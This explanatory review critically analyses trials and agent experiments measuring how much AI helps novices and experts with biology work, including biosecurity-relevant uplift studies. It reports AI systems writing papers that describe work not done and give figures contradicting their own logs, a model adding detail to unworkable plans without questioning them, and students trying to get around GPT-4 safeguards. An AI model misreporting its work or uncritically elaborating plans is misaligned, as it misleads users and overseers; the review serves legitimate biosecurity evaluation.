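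In these experiments, the models got quick results and could try again. *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) simulated a year of greenhouse experiments that took months and could not be undone. Three inexpensive models scored close to a grower's standard settings and clearly below a conventional optimisation program. They planted in two batches, so they never used measurements taken during a season to decide what to plant. Stronger models might have done better. Much laboratory work involves similar delays, but most agent tests don't include them.

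Other automated projects have been more successful, though they were not fully autonomous. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. Over six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost fell from $698 to $422 per gram. The researchers say that people only prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. But people had also picked the problem, and software checked every design before the robots ran it, so some of the model's mistakes would never have reached the laboratory. The baseline for the 40 percent saving was an earlier published result. A comparison with biologists who had the same robots and could test as many mixtures would better measure GPT-5's contribution.

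People did more in a chemistry project that Google and Molecule.one began in October 2026. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, another Chinese news report, describes how the AI system proposed a new reaction within three days and planned 384 experiments in half an hour. Chemists then changed the plan. Nearly all of the experiments failed. When the chemists tested the products, they found that two of the starting materials reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor the AI had foreseen. They ran some more experiments themselves before the AI planned another round, in which 37 of 96 attempts succeeded.

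The AI did a great deal of work, and a month is fast for a project of this kind. But it took chemists to find out why the experiments had failed. An agent might eventually have worked out the cause, because the one success in the first round did not involve the two incompatible materials, but a novice in charge could well have given up before then.

The biotechnology company Exin Therapeutics says that an agent chose a gene therapy for a mouse with epilepsy, decided where in the brain to inject it and controlled the needle. ynet's *ה-AI חשש לפגוע בעכבר; המדענים נאלצו למצוא מודל אחר* reports that a veterinary surgeon opened the skull and that the researchers required human approval of the injection plan. The researchers had also replaced the first model, which planned the experiment but refused to inject. When a fault misaligned the needle's coordinates, the agent detected the problem but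 had instructions not to change the code, so the researchers had a different agent fix it. The company has not yet published the experiment in a peer-reviewed journal.

The people in all three projects were professionals with expensive equipment, some of which is now for hire. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports that in March 2026 Ginkgo opened a service that quotes a price for running a laboratory procedure described in plain language. Such a service could spare a user some of the manual work, but it also gives the laboratory a chance to check what customers want to make.

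### What someone gets by passing the task on

A user who gives an agent a task in the evaluator's words can expect a result similar to the agent's score, but most users will have to word the task themselves.

Reilly and colleagues took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to the instructions, pointing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. Astra then got all five right. In one case, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. The added sentence told Astra to rank first whichever experiment could distinguish a cause from a factor that was merely present, and Astra went from meeting 4 of 20 criteria to 15.

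The added sentences helped even though they contained no new biology, whereas the extra biological detail in Lee and colleagues' instructions often did not help. The benefit seems to depend on whether the user can see where the agent is going wrong. An experienced scientist will sometimes see this and a novice seldom will, so the agent's score alone probably understates what experts could achieve with it. The size of the effect is uncertain because the people who wrote the hints knew the right answers and ran each task only once. The agent might have made some of the five decisions correctly on a second attempt without any hint.

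A user also has to notice when the agent has failed, and the agent's own report may hide the failure. In the Carnegie Mellon test, the nine systems wrote 135 papers about their results. According to Inc. Russia, none of the papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who had posed the problems, and about 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, most often because the system described work it had not done. Some papers gave figures that contradicted the system's own logs. GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine systems, marked the papers, and human scientists agreed with its judgements of quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact figures are doubtful. Still, someone who read only the finished paper could not have told that the work it described had not been done.

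Where the user still has to do physical steps, a model might help by looking at the work. IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* describes a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI photographed wrongly assembled IKEA furniture and gave models the photos and the instruction manual. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 80 percent, compared with 28 percent for the best model of November 2025. A backwards shelf is much easier to recognise than a failed experiment, which may look no different from a successful one. But if models get better at checking photographs of laboratory work, they could catch some errors that a novice would miss. A written question set would not measure this kind of help.

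### Do coding agents replace the skilled user?

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that a division biosecurity specialists used to make between two groups of AI systems is breaking down. Under that division, language models made knowledge available to novices, while specialised biological models helped experts do more advanced work. Coding agents can now operate specialised models for people who lack the skills, and may increasingly modify or build them too. If so, safety measures that depend on coding being difficult will not work for long.

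As a demonstration, Lukosiute, who had no background in biology, used Claude Code to repeat an earlier safety experiment on a biological model. The experiment had taken an expert several weeks, but she finished in a weekend and spent about $760. Righetti and colleagues chose a case that they believe adds no real danger, since better models for the same purpose are already public. The modified model improved clearly on the data used to train it, but its improvement on separate test data was not statistically significant.

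The demonstration supports only part of the argument. Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer, so she was a novice in biology but not in computing. She chose the hardware, adjusted settings and helped the agent through the installation. After a restart wiped the agent's memory of its earlier work, she told it to keep notes for later sessions. The agent also failed to repeat a correction it had made to the data before the restart, and she did not notice. The comparison with the expert is also imprecise, because she could use published code that did not exist when the expert did the work. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge most of this and say a precise claim would need a control group.

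Lee and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. Their agents could find and start the tools without much biological knowledge from the user, but tended to fail at handling data and running unsupervised, both of which an engineer can help with. There is therefore fairly good evidence that agents can substitute for a user's knowledge of biology, at least for work on a computer. The evidence that they can substitute for engineering skill is weaker, although the rapid improvement in RAND's DNA study suggests that this could also change quickly.

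Some barriers, such as missing data, have little to do with either skill. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost around $1 million to train at 2021 prices, while collecting the laboratory data it was trained on cost about $12 billion. An agent that writes excellent code doesn't supply data that nobody has gathered. It is unclear how often missing data is the obstacle, and Righetti and colleagues expect this to vary between biological problems.

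A fairer test of their argument would give the same agent and the same harmless task to people with neither skill, one or both, alongside control groups without the agent. If those with neither skill did about as well as the engineers, the agent would have replaced the skilled user for that task. If they got stuck where Lukosiute had stepped in, her engineering experience would have contributed more to the result than the demonstration suggests.

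## Trials of people using AI on computer-based biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran a trial that comes closer than most to separating a model's contribution from its user's. Novices attempted biology tasks with either AI or only the internet. Some of the tasks also have scores for the models alone and for experts without AI, so readers can calculate both the uplift and the gap between novices using AI and the models alone. All the work took place on a computer, so the results concern what people can find out, plan and program.

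### Two groups of novices

Ten of the participants had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months, they answered written and multiple-choice questions from six sets, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Because each person worked in both conditions, an unusually able or careful participant tended to raise both scores and did little to distort the comparison.

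The other 47 participants had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. They did longer coding tasks, typically one each, and Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. On these tasks, the scores with and without AI came from different people. With only about 15 people per task, chance could easily have put more of the able participants in one group.

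Alternation could shrink the measured uplift, because a participant might learn something from a model and use it on the next task without one. The sample was also small, with only ten participants, and a different ten might have scored noticeably differently. Most of the 206 questions were attempted by two people, so each participant gave about 40 answers.

The participants may not have been typical novices either. Some had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of the models than a beginner would. Zhang and colleagues also relied on participants to report their own backgrounds, and one control participant's notes mention "past wet lab work".

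Participants with AI could consult several mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Everyone could search the web, but controls had to use a setting that hides Google's AI summaries. Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it, and they could stop if they had made no progress since their last entry. Most of those doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave controls who got stuck little reason to keep going, which would have increased the measured uplift.

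### Uplift and gap by task set

The table gives the main scores that Zhang and colleagues report, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Task set | Control group | Novices with AI | Model alone | Experts without AI | Uplift | Gap to the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | – | 0.222 | 0.226 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.411 (average) | 0.310 | 0.309 | −0.002 |
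| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.492 (best) | 0.325 | – | 0.239 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 0.422 | 0.605 (best) | – | – | 0.183 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 0.278 | 0.211 (best) | – | – | −0.067 |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | – | – | 0.611 | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – | −0.048 | – |

The pathogen test ranks higher by uplift, but the molecular biology test ranks higher by gap, the amount by which novices using AI scored below the model alone. On the pathogen test, the novices gained 0.309 from AI and did as well as the average model. On the molecular biology test, they scored 0.239 below the best model, and their uplift must be between zero and 0.253 because they beat the control group, which couldn't score below zero. The gap is measured against the average model on the pathogen test and the best model on the molecular biology test,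 but the best model would have needed to score about 0.65 on the pathogen test to reverse the order by gap.

The gap can be negative even when the AI didn't help. On Long-Form Virology, novices with AI did slightly worse than the controls but still beat the average model, partly because two of the four models refused most or all of the requests and scored zero for them. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the gap is also negative, novices with AI beat the controls.

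Uplift is larger on the pathogen test when measured as a difference in scores, but larger on the virology test when measured as a ratio (5.4 compared with 4.0). The virology ratio is fragile because the controls got so few answers right. If each virology score rests on about 60 answers, the controls got about three right, and one more or one fewer would have changed the ratio to roughly four or eight.

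The scores are low partly because the scoring was strict. On the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests, a participant had to select every correct statement, and no incorrect ones, from a list of 4 to 10. If a list has six statements and AI raises a novice's chance of judging each one correctly from 70 to 85 percent, the chance of getting the whole question right rises from 12 to 38 percent. A modest improvement on each statement therefore more than triples the score. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct. On this more lenient measure, the novices with AI were still ahead at every half-hourly check.

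Results varied widely across the three coding tasks. Novices with AI did far better on the task about DNA fragments and significantly better on the one involving a laboratory robot, but nobody in either group scored on the third. An uplift of zero can mean that the AI didn't help, or that the task was too hard for any help to affect the scores.

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight task sets on which AI did not raise the average. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they gave every participant the key research paper at the start, so nobody needed a model to find it. In support of this explanation, one control participant wrote that the task was more manageable without AI than tasks that required a lot of searching. If the explanation is right, AI helps novices on other tasks partly by finding and explaining the right document.

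The results for this task are hard to interpret, however. The novices with AI did better on one of its six parts, and the controls did better on three. The instructions also accidentally left out something the last part required. AI made no clear difference on Long-Form Virology, the longest task, which had a limit of 13 hours. Scale AI, which ran the trial with SecureBio, nevertheless writes in its summary that the largest differences appeared on longer, more complex tasks.

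### What "4.16 times" means

Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than controls. This number is an *odds ratio*. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 5 percent chance has odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. If p is the control group's accuracy and OR is the odds ratio, then

accuracy with AI = (OR × p) ÷ (1 − p + OR × p)

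When p is 5 percent, this comes to about 18 percent, which agrees with the paper's adjusted accuracies of approximately 5 percent without AI and over 17 percent with it. The ratio of the two accuracies, called the *risk ratio*, is about 3.4. "Times more accurate" would normally mean the risk ratio, so the headline overstates the result.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87. Given the controls' accuracy of 5 percent, this corresponds to an accuracy of 12 to 27 percent with AI, or 2.4 to 5.3 times as high.

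Odds ratios and risk ratios are close when success is rare, but they diverge as it becomes more common. If the controls had been right half the time, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant an accuracy of 81 percent with AI, only 1.6 times higher, so it would be a mistake to apply the headline figure of 4.16 to an easier task. Neither ratio shows that the novices with AI, at 17 percent accuracy, were still wrong more than four times out of five.

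### Unequal conditions

Novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or ask a colleague, while the novices had up to 90 minutes for questions of the same kind and could use several models. The experts would probably have done better with more time, and better still with AI. The result suggests that AI can make up for a novice's lack of training relative to a hurried expert without AI. It doesn't show how much training would still help if both groups had AI.

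The novices' lead over the experts was also small. On the virology test it was 0.055, and with about 60 answers, chance alone would typically move a score of 0.277 by about 0.06 in either direction.

The models might also have scored higher on the short questions with tools and more than one attempt, which would have widened the gap. But the best model on each test is a demanding comparison, because a novice doesn't know in advance which model that will be. The average model better indicates what someone would score by choosing one model and copying its answer. On the pathogen test, that person could have expected to score 0.411 after a few minutes' work, almost exactly what the novices scored with up to an hour and a half.

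Models have also improved since the trial. According to Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), Claude Mythos Preview alone scored 0.574 on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice the score of Zhang and colleagues' novices using 2025 models. Novices might also score higher with the newer model, so the gap between AI alone and novices using AI has not necessarily grown.

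### What the novices did with the models

Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to classify the notes participants wrote after each task. According to these classifications, 93.5 percent of participants with AI used it for research, 80.5 percent asked it directly for answers, and 83.1 percent tried to verify what it told them. Participants counted as verifying even if they did so only once, so they may have accepted most answers unchecked.

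The percentages also need some caution, because the trial had 57 participants and 83.1 percent does not correspond to a whole number of people in any group of 57 or fewer. All three figures fit a total of 77, so they may count some participants more than once, perhaps separately for each task set.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to AI added 37 percentage points to the share of responses in which a participant corrected a major error. They suggest that these corrections may explain the benefit of AI better than its explanations do, although only 12 percent of participants rated finding errors as its most useful function. The estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 6 to 67 points, and it looks too high. The AI classifier found any major correction for only 17 percent of participants with AI and 10 percent of controls. Zhang and colleagues warn against using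 those simple percentages to compare the groups, but a rise of 37 points is hard to reconcile with them.

Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but this does not prove they should have checked less. They may have deferred when several models agreed, and models are more likely to agree on the questions they get right. A trial could test the effect of deference by telling a random half of the novices to accept the model's answer and the rest to check it.

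Participants in both groups were overconfident. When novices with AI reported 100 percent confidence, their average accuracy was only about 45 percent, compared with roughly 35 percent for equally confident controls. By this measure, AI improved their *calibration*, which is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. But novices with AI also reported very high confidence much more often, so AI could improve calibration and still leave people with more mistakes that they don't plan to check. For example, if novices with AI were certain of 60 answers in 100 and controls were certain of 20, then at these accuracy rates the novices with AI would have 33 confident wrong answers and the controls would have 13.

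Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of participants with AI had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This figure also comes from the notes, and it includes everyone whose notes did not mention such difficulty. The questions after each task covered unhelpful and frustrating responses, but none was specifically about safeguards. The classifier also recorded model refusals for 22 percent of controls, who had no model, so some of its labels may be wrong. The safeguards probably did not stop many people in this trial, but the method is not precise enough to support a figure as exact as 89.6 percent.

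### The trials of 2024

OpenAI's trial in January 2024 was, as far as the company knew, the largest human study of AI and biological risk at that time. The participants were 50 experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five questions about different stages of creating a biological threat, and graders who did not know which answers involved AI marked them on a ten-point scale.

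Experts with access to GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. On completeness, which measured the amount of necessary detail, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of the differences met the strict threshold for statistical significance that OpenAI set because it was testing many differences at once. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

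With 25 people in each of the four groups, the trial could detect only very large effects. OpenAI argues that ordinary significance tests may not suit an early warning system, because they are designed to avoid false alarms and such a system should above all avoid missing a real danger. This is a reasonable argument for taking the 0.88 seriously, but the true effect could still have been close to zero. GPT-4 also had no tools and could not browse the web, so the results are weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

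RAND's red-team study of the same year, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, had teams plan an attack over a much longer period. Teams using one of the two models tested scored slightly lower than teams with only the internet, and teams using the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. RAND concluded that language models did not yet increase access to dangerous information, while OpenAI thought GPT-4 might increase it for experts. OpenAI suggests that its larger sample, different scoring and use of a model that did not refuse requests could explain the disagreement. But the two trials' results differed less than their conclusions, since both found only small differences that chance could have produced.

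Neither trial appears to have tested the model alone on the whole task, so the difference between its performance and that of people using it is unknown.

### Anthropic's trials with novices and biologists

In 2025, Anthropic switched from asking people separate questions to asking them for a complete plan. In controlled trials described on its Frontier Red Team site, participants had up to two days to plan how someone might acquire a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic reported one of these trials in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had 8 to 10 members hired by Anthropic through two contractors, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans.

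Zhang and colleagues describe these as trials with novices. They write that the uplift was notable and contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections, though they criticise the group sizes. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared Anthropic with six other developers, including OpenAI, and listed no such trial for any of the six. It evidently left out OpenAI's 2024 trial.

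Anthropic later recruited biologists with PhD-level training to write a protocol for a difficult virology task, and reported the trial in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card (November 2025). Deloitte designed the scoring, which included 18 possible critical failures. The table compares this trial with earlier ones and adds the control score implied by each uplift ratio.

| Model | Score with the model | Uplift as a ratio | Implied control score | Uplift as a difference | Critical failures with the model |
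|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.305 | 0.098 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.274 | 0.224 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.339 | 0.329 | 5.8 |

Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the ratio rose by 8 percent but the difference rose by 47 percent. One reason is that the later groups had four days instead of two, and the control groups did better with the extra time. Anthropic therefore rightly compared each model with the control group from its own trial.

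Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of more than 2 would be an important warning sign. The uplift for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, and it would have reached 2 if the controls had averaged 0.334 instead of 0.339. With ten people using the model and eleven controls, a difference that small is not statistically meaningful, so the result is better described as roughly at the threshold. Anthropic called the threshold highly conservative, since a protocol with even one critical failure would probably not work.

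The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar trial that also tested the model alone. Six controls had only the internet, ten biologists had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. The biologists had 16 hours each. In five further runs, Mythos Preview did the task as an agent.

| Who did the task | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
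| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the controls, and the agent working alone did about as well as the biologists with the model. The difference of 0.3 failures between the twelve people and the five runs could easily be due to chance. The agent's protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those biologists' protocols, so a typical run was at least as good as the typical biologist's work with the same model. The best biologist had two critical failures, fewer than any of the runs, which had three to five. However, the best result was more likely to come from a person because there were more than twice as many people as runs.

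Unlike Zhang and colleagues' novices on most tests, these biologists did not clearly do much worse with the model than it did alone, but they don't seem to have done much better on average either. The agent may have had an advantage because Anthropic gave it a wider set of tools, to see whether these would improve on the results people got with the model.

No participant produced a complete protocol. Any one critical failure was enough to make the whole procedure fail, so the model greatly improved the biologists' scores without enabling any of them to finish the task. Even a perfect protocol would still need laboratory work, and Anthropic warns that success in writing one may be a poor predictor of success in carrying it out.

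In a second trial with Mythos Preview, ten biologists each developed a scenario for a catastrophic biological event. The graders judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. They noticed that the model sometimes added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

### Do experts gain more than novices?

A fair comparison of uplift by expertise requires at least four groups, experts and novices with and without AI, working on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues had no group of experts with AI. Anthropic tested novices and biologists on different tasks, so the two groups' uplift ratios can't be compared.

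OpenAI's trial did have the four groups, and its experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as its students. But the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version. Refusals or technical errors occurred in about 10 percent of the students' conversations and 1 percent of the experts', and some students spent a lot of time trying to get around the safeguards. The experts' larger gain may therefore have come from their version of the model. On two of the five tasks, access to GPT-4 brought the students up to the level of experts without it.

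Anthropic's more recent results are mixed on whether people with more expertise get more out of AI. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, Anthropic reports a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic concluded from its chemical tests that the model provided more capability to users with more expertise, though people without specialist knowledge also benefited. In the same card, Anthropic describes an exercise in which biologists worked with people skilled at using AI to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams.

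Anthropic took this to suggest that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but the evidence is thin. If specialist knowledge made no difference, two generalist teams would take the first two places one time in five, and they could also do so if it gave specialists a modest advantage. Every team had AI, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

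The two findings could both be right. An expert can get better work out of a model than a novice and still gain less from it, because the expert already does well without it. If AI takes a novice from 10 to 40 points and an expert from 60 to 80, the novice's uplift is 30 points and the expert's is 20, even though the expert still scores higher. How much each gain adds to the danger depends on who is likely to attempt misuse.

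When Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September 2026 system card, the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. In its wider testing of the model, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. In the crop exercise, for example, the model did not mention a trade-off between several of the plant's resistance genes, but the specialists noticed it.

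## Trials of novices in the laboratory

A written protocol is useful only to someone who can carry it out, and trials on a computer can't show who can. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested 153 novices in a laboratory, in the largest trial of this kind, which Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers explains that they ran the trial because OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether novices could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

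### Eight weeks without a teacher

Hong and colleagues recruited adults around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. These novices were not typical of the public. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The 127 who took a test of nonverbal reasoning averaged about 115, against a population average of 100.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a control group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the safety filters that normally block some requests. They blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four people in the control group later said they had occasionally used AI anyway, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

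All participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and repeat a task as often as they liked. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included things they didn't need. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the core sequence, which imitated how a scientist would make a virus from its genetic code. As a precaution, the researchers kept the tasks separate, so participants did not make the virus from the DNA they had assembled.

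| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| Full core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

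Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of the full core sequence as their main outcome. Five people in the control group and four in the AI group completed it. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant.

### How the results fit together

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome but better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers estimated about a 1.4-fold effect of AI when they combined all the tasks. These results are compatible because they measure different things and most are very uncertain.

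The main outcome depends on only nine people. If three more participants with AI had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 ranges from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6, so a 1.4-fold increase is well within it.

The core sequence also requires the same person to succeed at all three tasks. In the control group, nine people produced the virus, and five of them also assembled the DNA correctly. In the AI group, 14 produced the virus, but only four of them also assembled the DNA. A group can therefore do better on most tasks but worse on the whole sequence if different people succeed at different tasks. With numbers this small, the difference in overlap could easily be due to chance.

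If success at DNA assembly had been unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have finished. The actual numbers were higher, probably because some participants were more able or persistent than others. Here too, multiplying the success rates of separate steps gives the wrong answer for the whole task.

The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture. Participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of controls, a statistically significant difference. However, Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which detects only differences in AI's favour and so reaches significance more easily. They also did not adjust for testing several tasks. The benefit is plausible,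 but it might not appear in a repeat of the trial.

Part of the AI group's lead in virus production may come from its lead in cell culture, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt the virus. Among those who succeeded at cell culture, 14 of 53 people with AI (26 percent) produced the virus, compared with 9 of 42 controls (21 percent). This gives a ratio of 1.23, instead of the 1.54 in the table.

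The 22 steps overlap even more, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts as a success on the first four. If one group happens to have more people who start a task, it will tend to stay ahead for several steps. A lead on 21 of the 22 steps is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent coin tosses, where 21 or more heads would come up about once in 180,000 tries. Hong and colleagues allowed for this by analysing how far each person got in each task. They put the probability that AI helped at between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

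The tally also depends on which steps the researchers counted. Before the trial, they set a halfway mark for each task, and ten people in each group reached it on virus production. If the list of 22 steps had used that mark instead of the lower one, the AI group would not have been ahead on that task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the tally as 16 of 17 steps, so it evidently uses a different list.

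The estimate of 1.4 times, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62, is for the effect of AI on a typical task of this kind. It comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted to all five tasks at once, after seeing how few people finished. The same model gives 1.32 for the core sequence, even though fewer people in the AI group finished it. The model assumes AI has a broadly similar effect on each task, so including the better results for cell culture and virus production raises the estimate for everything else.

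This assumption is reasonable if AI helps in a general way, for example by explaining equipment and terms, but less so if it helps with one task and misleads people in another. A later analysis of participants' conversations suggests that this happened with DNA assembly, so the figure of 1.4 may average a benefit with a failure.

### What size of effect the trial could detect

*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference when there really is one of a given size. It depends on the number of people and on how often the control group succeeds. If p₀ is the control group's success rate, p₁ is the AI group's rate and n is the number of people in each group, then a one-sided 5 percent test has 80 percent power when approximately

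p₁ − p₀ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √{[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ n}

The number 1.645 comes from the 5 percent test and 0.842 from the 80 percent power. With p₀ = 0.066 and n = 77, the two sides are equal when p₁ is about 0.20. AI would therefore have had to roughly triple the success rate, from 6.6 to about 20 percent, for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The researchers used an exact test, which is a little stricter than this approximation, so the true requirement is slightly higher.

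Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting much higher success rates. They assumed that 18.8 percent of controls and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish, and 75 people in each group would have given 90 percent power to detect a difference that large. With the control group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing and 73 percent power to detect a tripling.

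If AI really makes novices 1.4 times as likely to finish, then by the same approximation the trial had only about a 15 percent chance of finding a significant difference, and there was about a 20 percent chance that fewer people would finish in the AI group than in the control group. Detecting an effect of that size with 80 percent power would take about 1,300 people in each group.

Four of the 77 people succeeded, which implies a true success rate of roughly 2 to 13 percent, well below the 40 percent the researchers had planned for. Mid-2025 models clearly did not enable most novices to do this work in eight weeks, but the trial can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

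The AI group's success rate was 14 percentage points higher on cell culture and 3 points lower on DNA assembly. When planning the trial, the researchers had expected AI to help most with DNA assembly, raising success by 27 points, and least with cell culture, raising it by 5. The result is surprising because cell culture depends heavily on manual technique and a trained eye, while DNA assembly involves more planning and sequence analysis, which a computer might be expected to do well.

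### The pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller study instead used a task that was too easy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a wet lab, spent three days trying to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's model o1.

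| Outcome | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If AI made no difference, the AI group would still do at least as well as it did in the first row about one time in four. By the last row, the groups differed by one person. Experts stepped in when a participant got stuck, sometimes by helping to write a prompt, and gave guidance before the second attempt. This help probably raised the success rate in both groups and narrowed the difference between them. The paper acknowledges that the pilot was too small to give statistically significant results.

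In early sessions, the researchers watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which they had expected untrained people to prefer. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to reading text. Its instructions also frequently included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

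According to the pilot paper, formal tests of statistical significance make little sense for studies like this one, and researchers should instead record in detail where people go wrong. A count of successes among ten people does provide very little information. But without a control group of reasonable size, detailed observation can't show that AI caused an improvement. It is better at explaining why an improvement did or did not occur. The Active Site trial produced enough records both to test whether AI caused an improvement and to explain the result.

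### What the novices did with the models

Participants with access to AI in Active Site's trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They did fewer web searches than the controls and used the models more than any single website. Some hardly used the models, so the trial measured the effect of having access to AI, which may be smaller than the effect of using it.

Both groups named YouTube as a helpful resource more often than any other, including any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video can better convey how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI because participants divided their use among models from three companies, none of which accounted for more than 42 percent of it, so any mentions of AI were probably divided too.

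Participants can also send a model photographs of their work, but about 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could not count images sent to Claude. Across the AI group, people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is weak evidence that photographs don't help, since people may send more of them when their work is going badly.

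Participants with AI became less confident that it helped, while the control group became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI group's disappointment seems to have been with the models and not just with the work.

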